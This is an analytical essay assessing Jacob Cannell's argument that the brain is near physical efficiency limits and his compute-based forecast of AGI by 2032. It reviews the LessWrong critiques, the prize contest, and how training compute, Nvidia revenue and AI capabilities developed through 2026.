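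Estimates of how close conventional chips are to their limit also differ. Cannell concludes from a 2012 analysis by Ralph Cavin and colleagues that GPUs could eventually hold 100 times as many transistors as in 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, adds up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage in CMOS, the standard technology for chips. Its central estimate is that efficiency could improve roughly 200-fold over the processors of the time. If that is right, conventional chips can improve much further than Cannell thought.

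### Thermodynamic limits and engineering limits

Cannell's physics argument attracted little attention until 2023, when he used it against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which would leave a self-improving AI much room to exceed the brain's efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, challenged each step of Cannell's calculation.

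DaemonicSigil agreed that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but pointed out that a computer can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit. Only the Landauer minimum of about 0.02 eV has to become heat, which lowers the minimum heat from erasing a bit by a factor of about 50.

The disagreement about multiplication is larger. Brains may multiply with analog devices, but no law of physics requires a computer to do so. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits of input, so the minimum energy is 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's 6,000 eV. At 0.32 eV each, 10 watts would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁰ multiplications a second.

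DaemonicSigil also argued that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it can in principle recover the launch energy when it stops.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat instead of recovering it. Brains and all commercial chips work this way. Reversible computers might do better in theory, but hardly anyone was working on them, and he doubted that they would ever be practical at room temperature. He called the 0.32 eV figure nonsense because it ignored how engineers would build and wire a real multiplier. This is a reasonable complaint about near-term chips, since ordinary digital circuits discard many intermediate results. In his original post, Cannell had estimated that digital multipliers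 only start to beat analog ones at around eight bits.

Another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits for computation" sounds much stronger than "near the limit unless someone makes reversible computing work". Cannell said this was fair and that he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation".

The concession makes this a claim about an engineering limit. DaemonicSigil's main complaint was that people treat an argument from thermodynamics as almost a proof, but Cannell's argument depends on which technologies look practical. It assumes, for instance, that nobody will make superconducting wires work in computers, although superconductors that need only liquid nitrogen for cooling already exist. An engineering limit like this may hold for decades, but a new invention can remove it.

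### The prize

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Cannell's analysis had impressed him, and he was puzzled that so few people discussed it. He said he would reward entries that advanced the technical debate, whichever side they took. Cannell offered to match the prize money.

Yudkowsky pointed out that each signal at a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and moves thousands of ions across membranes, and that the cell then spends energy pumping them all back. He couldn't see how this process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit of efficiency. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to store a connection strength, multiply by it and update it precisely. Yudkowsky didn't think that explained a 10,000-fold redundancy.

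Cannell's answer depends on how precise synapses have to be. The measurements he cites for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, average about five bits. Each extra bit requires four times as many particles, so five bits require only about 1,000, or 1/64 as many as eight bits. Cannell argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy use, and that learning requires more precision than using what has been learned. Both points are plausible, but the required precision is uncertain enough that his estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten.

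The longest argument was about the energy chips lose in their wires. Steven Byrnes, who had earlier defended the lifetime anchor against Cotra, explained his view in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. Since the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, they lose up to a million times more than they need to. Byrnes listed several possible fixes, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Some have worked in the laboratory, but he didn't expect commercial versions soon.

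He also explained why Cannell's theory fits real chips so well. Standard electronics formulas, at the usual voltage, predict roughly the same losses as the row of tiles does, so the match that Cannell found persuasive doesn't favour his theory over the textbook one.

Another participant, spxtr, tested the theory on a coaxial cable. Over 100 metres, the cable turns about nine-tenths of a one-watt signal into heat, but in theory it can carry 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is about two centimetres thick, so it is weak evidence about what would fit on a chip. Cannell could still defend his limit for electronic devices packed as densely as possible, but he came to regret calling it fundamental.

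Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest, announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes each won $150. Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but he was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in the design of brains and computers were sensible. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the specific calculations by Byrnes and spxtr.

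### Efficient hardware and efficient learning

The brain's learning algorithm might be imperfect even if its hardware were perfect. P counts operations, so the forecast also depends on machines learning about as much from each operation as brains do. A commenter under the award post pointed out that a person may take minutes to multiply two decimal numbers, so a human performs less than 0.01 FLOP/s on that literal task. Energy per operation doesn't measure how a brain arranges its operations, which affects what it can achieve.

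Cannell discusses learning in *Brain Efficiency*, mostly with examples from vision. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what they see, and each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. That allows only a dozen to a hundred steps, so he thinks there is little room to reduce that number. He extends this conclusion to the rest of the cortex because its regions can learn to process different senses.

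His evidence on data efficiency is more mixed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as Cannell thinks a professional plays in ten years. But it examined many more imagined positions per move than a person can. He calculated that if it had learned as much as a human from each position, a computer a million times faster than a brain should have needed about five minutes, whereas AlphaZero took 30 hours. For language, he estimated that models like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. He attributed this partly to their training on text alone, without the sights and experiences that give words their meaning.

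One critic called Cannell's case on software "far weaker" than his case on hardware, because Cannell had no general argument that a reasoning program couldn't greatly outperform the brain. Cannell agreed that it was "softer and less quantitative", but said that his record supported it, since he had predicted the success of scaling well in advance. That record is evidence that more compute improves networks, but much weaker evidence that networks learn as efficiently as people.

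### What the forecast loses if the claim is false

The forecast would change little if the critics are right that future computers could be thousands of times more efficient than a brain. It depends on how much computation developers can afford, and better chips would make computation cheaper. Energy also isn't the main constraint. Byrnes noted that electricity for a machine that matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less than his local minimum wage.

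A higher estimate of the brain's computation would weaken Cannell's model more, because it would raise the 10²⁵ FLOP total by the same factor. But the critics showed only that a different kind of machine could do the same work with less energy, not that the brain computes more than Cannell thinks. His count of synapses and firing rates doesn't depend on the argument about physical limits, and the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed is only ten times Cannell's figure. Without the physical ceiling, a total of 10²⁷ is harder to rule out, but the critics gave no new reason to expect it.

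The argument from the end of Moore's law holds up worst. If conventional chips can still become 200 times more efficient, a slowdown in the next few years would probably come from manufacturing costs or other practical problems, and it would count against the forecast, as slower hardware progress normally would. Cannell would then have to rely on companies buying more of the existing chips.

Cannell's predicted date is more at risk from his assumption about learning than from his claim about the brain's efficiency. The physics doesn't bear on that assumption, because a network on perfectly efficient hardware could still need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing.

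## The forecast of AGI by 2032 and its record since 2022

Cannell's formula has no dates in it, so to forecast one he needed to know how fast training compute would grow. He used *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. They found that the training compute of more than 100 notable systems doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law, and about every six months once deep learning took off. A separate group of very large models appeared around 2015, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

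Cannell extended the two recent trends, lowered them to allow for slowing hardware, and marked when they would reach the P of four brains.

| Brain | P (operations) | When AI should be about as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Mid-1990s |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 2012–2016 |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2016–2024 |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 2026–2032 |

He expected specialised systems somewhat earlier, with human-level vision or language around 2024, give or take three years. Only the human row is really a forecast, since most of the other dates had already passed when he wrote.

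### From a compute level to a 75% chance

In a footnote, Cannell explains how a training project's compute affects its chance of producing AGI. Below the human level of compute, the chance is close to zero. It then rises along an S-curve, which flattens because a project with several orders of magnitude more compute than a brain probably has enough, though it can still fail for other reasons. Cannell drew the human level as a band about one order of magnitude wide. He put most of the probability of AGI's arrival between when the first projects enter that band and when most large projects are above it.

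In the comments, Cannell added that any single model with human-level compute has only a small chance of becoming AGI, so the forecast depends on many attempts. For example, if 30 projects each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 79%. Real projects share most of their methods, so they would tend to fail together, and the chance would be lower.

Nobody can calculate Cannell's 75% from his model, because he didn't specify the height of the S-curve or the number of projects. He described the figure as a rough guess at what a more detailed model would predict, adjusted for ways the forecast could fail. One commenter noticed that the conclusion didn't follow directly from the model and saw this as an advantage over Cotra's report, which they said offered "false numerical precision". That is fair, but a subjective probability still needs reasons, and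 Cannell's are mostly his replies to the objections that hardware progress might stop, that the human brain might be special, and that companies might prefer narrow AI.

### The price of a human-sized training run

Cannell answered the hardware objection with both an argument about physical limits and a cost estimate. One H100 GPU running at its peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 2.8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 90 years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. Chips don't run at peak speed throughout training, so Cannell allowed up to 1,000 GPU-years, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars.

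This allowance was about right. His figure for peak speed assumes very low-precision arithmetic and a feature that skips half the multiplications, and developers rarely trained large models that way. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that speed, the total is about 800 GPU-years, or $14–21 million at $2–3 per GPU-hour.

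The price has since fallen further. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000, so 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million. The commenter used the smaller number as a rough estimate of the compute in a human lifetime, and thought that cheap runs of this size were a real reason to expect AGI sooner. But the commenter thought that without the success of language models, this and the general growth of AI research would not justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Cannell, who wrote that "ideas are cheap, hardware is not", was much more confident that the right algorithms would follow once researchers could afford to test them.

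### Whether the human brain is special

Cannell thinks the human brain is a standard primate brain, only larger and with a longer childhood to learn in. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimates that each of these changes roughly tripled the compute used for learning, for a total increase of about ten times. If human intelligence instead comes from a special brain design, AI could pass the human level of P and still lack something essential.

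Cannell argues that a factor of ten could produce the much larger difference between human and ape technology because it took our ancestors past a threshold where they could pass on inventions accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate. Larger brains and longer childhoods then became more useful, which sped up the process. Unlike other animals, which learn only from their own lives, people also learn through language from a compressed record of other people's lives. Cannell puts one person's input at 10¹⁶ bits and humanity's at 10²⁷, or 100 billion lifetimes' worth.

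Cannell argues that if the human brain had a major new component, neuroscientists would probably have found it by now. Other mammals have the same main parts, including the neocortex, cerebellum and thalamus, and these do similar jobs. Elephants have bigger brains than people but only about a third as many neurons in the cortex, so explaining why they haven't developed technology doesn't require a special human brain design.

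The anatomy is good evidence that humans did not evolve a new brain structure, but weaker evidence that they did not evolve new connections between existing ones. James Rilling and colleagues reported in 2008 that a bundle of fibres connecting the language areas is much more extensive in humans than in chimpanzees. Cannell could call this an adjustment to an existing design, but AI researchers also make progress by adjusting existing designs, sometimes saving a lot of compute.

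His other main argument is that early humans evolved too quickly for evolution to have changed more than a few settings of the primate brain. They evolved over roughly a million years, or 100,000 generations. The Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared, lasted about 20 million years, and because many animals then lived for less than a year, it spanned at least 200 times as many generations. The shorter period makes a complicated new mechanism unlikely, but a few changed settings might still make learning much more efficient. Counting from the split with chimpanzees, six or seven million years ago, would also at least triple the number of human generations.

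Cannell also points out that AI has repeatedly mastered skills that people thought were uniquely human, first planning in chess, then pattern recognition, then language. People who bet on one of those skills were wrong, but AI could still lack an important ability that nobody has singled out as a test.

I think Cannell is probably right that humans have no special organ of general intelligence, but his explanation creates a problem for his formula. A person who grew up without language would have about the same P as a physicist, so P can't explain the difference between them. Cannell's suggestion to treat culture as an improvement in data quality is reasonable, but it means data quality can matter as much as compute.

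### Incentives to build narrow AI

Cannell suggests that companies able to build AGI might stop just short of it, because the legal, political and public-relations risks of full generality could outweigh the profits, especially if it is hard to make AGI behave as intended. Even well-behaved systems might seem so human that people would sympathise with them and regard their use as slavery.

He found this argument "somewhat compelling" in the near term, but thought it would delay AGI by years rather than decades, because building AGI would eventually become so cheap and easy that it couldn't be prevented. One commenter considered the argument the best objection in the post, and added that limited data and the practical benefits of small models would also push companies towards specialised systems.

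So far, this has not happened. Companies sell small models, but the leading developers compete mainly on general-purpose models, and several openly aim to build AGI. Companies seem to have cared more about a general model's ability to serve many markets than about the risks Cannell described.

### Economic growth and Nvidia's revenue

Cannell checked his date against an economic model by David Roodman, a researcher who fitted a curve to world economic output over thousands of years. Growth has sped up over that period, and if the pattern continues, the median projection has output reaching infinity around 2047. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but Cannell was interested in the path towards it, along which world output would rise from $80 trillion in 2022 to about $1,000 trillion in 2037, or about 18% a year.

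He argued that AGI could make such growth possible by adding workers. If each AI worker needed one H100, at a cost of somewhat more than $10,000 a year, replacing half the American workforce would take about 60 million GPUs and 60 gigawatts of power. If the GPUs lasted two years, Nvidia would have to sell 30 million a year, for about $300 billion. Its data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year by Cannell's figure and growing by 80% a year. At that rate it would reach $300 billion around 2028, the middle of the range he had projected for AGI from his compute trend.

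Nvidia reached that level about two years early. Its data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and $75.2 billion in the following quarter (Fortune, 2026). NVIDIA then reported $89.0 billion for the next quarter and $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October. Revenue over the four quarters totalled $334 billion, whereas growth of 80% a year would have produced about $105 billion by then.

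The revenue shows that Cannell correctly expected a huge increase in spending on AI chips, and even underestimated it. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. In his scenario, $300 billion bought enough machines to replace half the American workforce, but no such replacement has happened. Nvidia's leading chips also cost several times the $10,000 he assumed, so the same money buys far fewer chips than in his scenario.

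Roodman's curve, which Cannell used as a check, has done worse. Cannell read it as predicting that world output would double between 2022 and 2028, which requires growth of 12% a year, but output grew by only about 3% a year through 2025. AGI could still cause a sudden acceleration.

### Training compute since 2022

Cannell predicted that training runs with the amount of compute he considered human-level would begin around 2026, but the first had already finished when he published his forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites outside estimates that leading models have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before Cannell's forecast.

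Compute grew faster than the trend Cannell used. Google's PaLM had used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by April 2022. At one doubling every ten months, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁵ in late 2023. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, now estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. His allowance for slowing hardware made his date even later.

As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was the 2025 run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 50 human lifetimes by Cannell's count. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may well exist. If fivefold growth a year continued after Grok 4, the largest run would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

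When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are useful for tracking the industry but unsuitable for testing Cannell's formula, because they rely on the assumption that compute and performance are correlated.

Human-sized training runs have also become routine. By December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, according to Lee (2025). Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 225 a month by the end of 2027.

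### What AI can do in late 2026

Cannell's forecast for language has held up well. By 2024, the best models matched or beat most people on many tests of writing and question answering. Models in late 2026 also prove famous open conjectures in mathematics and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

METR, which evaluates AI, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Succeeding half the time on tasks of that length is still some way from doing a whole job reliably for months.

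Robots are further behind, as Cannell expected. He pointed out that a robot has to carry its own power supply, and GPUs small enough to fit inside one can move only about as much data per second as a honey bee's brain. A data centre could control the robot remotely, but that creates other problems. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived before driverless cars were common. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but no robot can do the range of physical work an ordinary person can.

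AI in 2026 is well above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Cannell named no test for AGI, so even after 2032 people may disagree about whether his forecast came true. If AGI has to match people in all areas, including physical work, it has not arrived yet.

### Why AGI did not arrive with the compute

GPT-4 had more than enough compute for AGI by Cannell's count, but neither it nor the larger models that soon followed were AGI. One explanation is that P leaves out something important, such as how much a system learns from each operation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than before. By then, developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

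However, Cannell expected software to catch up with a delay, after many teams could experiment at this scale. According to Lee's figures, such experiments became easy only around 2025, so researchers have not had long to look for better algorithms.

I find this defence reasonable but incomplete. Cannell put most of the probability between the first human-sized run and the time when most large projects exceed the human level. The first date was 2022, and according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, most of the largest known models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by September 2025. If the S-curve were as steep as his graph implied, AGI should probably have arrived by now or be very close. The delay is evidence that compute alone determines the date less precisely than he thought, though rapid progress since GPT-4 fits his broader claim that more compute brings more capability.

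He revised the model slightly in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, written a month after GPT-4's release. He gave no new date but said that AGI would need "GPT4-ish" training compute, and he widened his estimate of the compute a brain uses in a human lifetime to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. He suggested that networks with that much compute still fell short because memory traffic matters too. By his estimate, a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes while learning, but GPUs do 100 to 1,000 operations per byte moved.

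On that measure, matching the top of the brain's range would take 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If growth continued at Epoch AI's rate, the largest training runs would reach this level between about the end of 2025 and mid-2027. This would explain the delay and bring the human milestone close to Cannell's original window. But he added memory traffic to the comparison after GPT-4 had come out, and the addition fits poorly with his statement in the same essay that GPT-4's compute is about enough.

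### Other forecasts

A more recent forecast based on compute gives a somewhat later date than Cannell's. The AI Futures Model extrapolates "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as additional computation, and includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a median of January 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work, a higher bar than Cannell's AGI. Like Cannell, Lifland used a model to inform his judgment. His date was about a year and a half earlier than the model's output because he thought the model left out ways that AI could speed up chip development and the wider economy.

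At the other extreme, Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. One reason was that about three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI. Cannell could agree with those experts, since he also expected that AGI might need new algorithms. He and Bouchard disagree about how hard those algorithms will be to find now that researchers can test so many ideas at the scale of a human brain, and a survey about scaling language models doesn't settle that.
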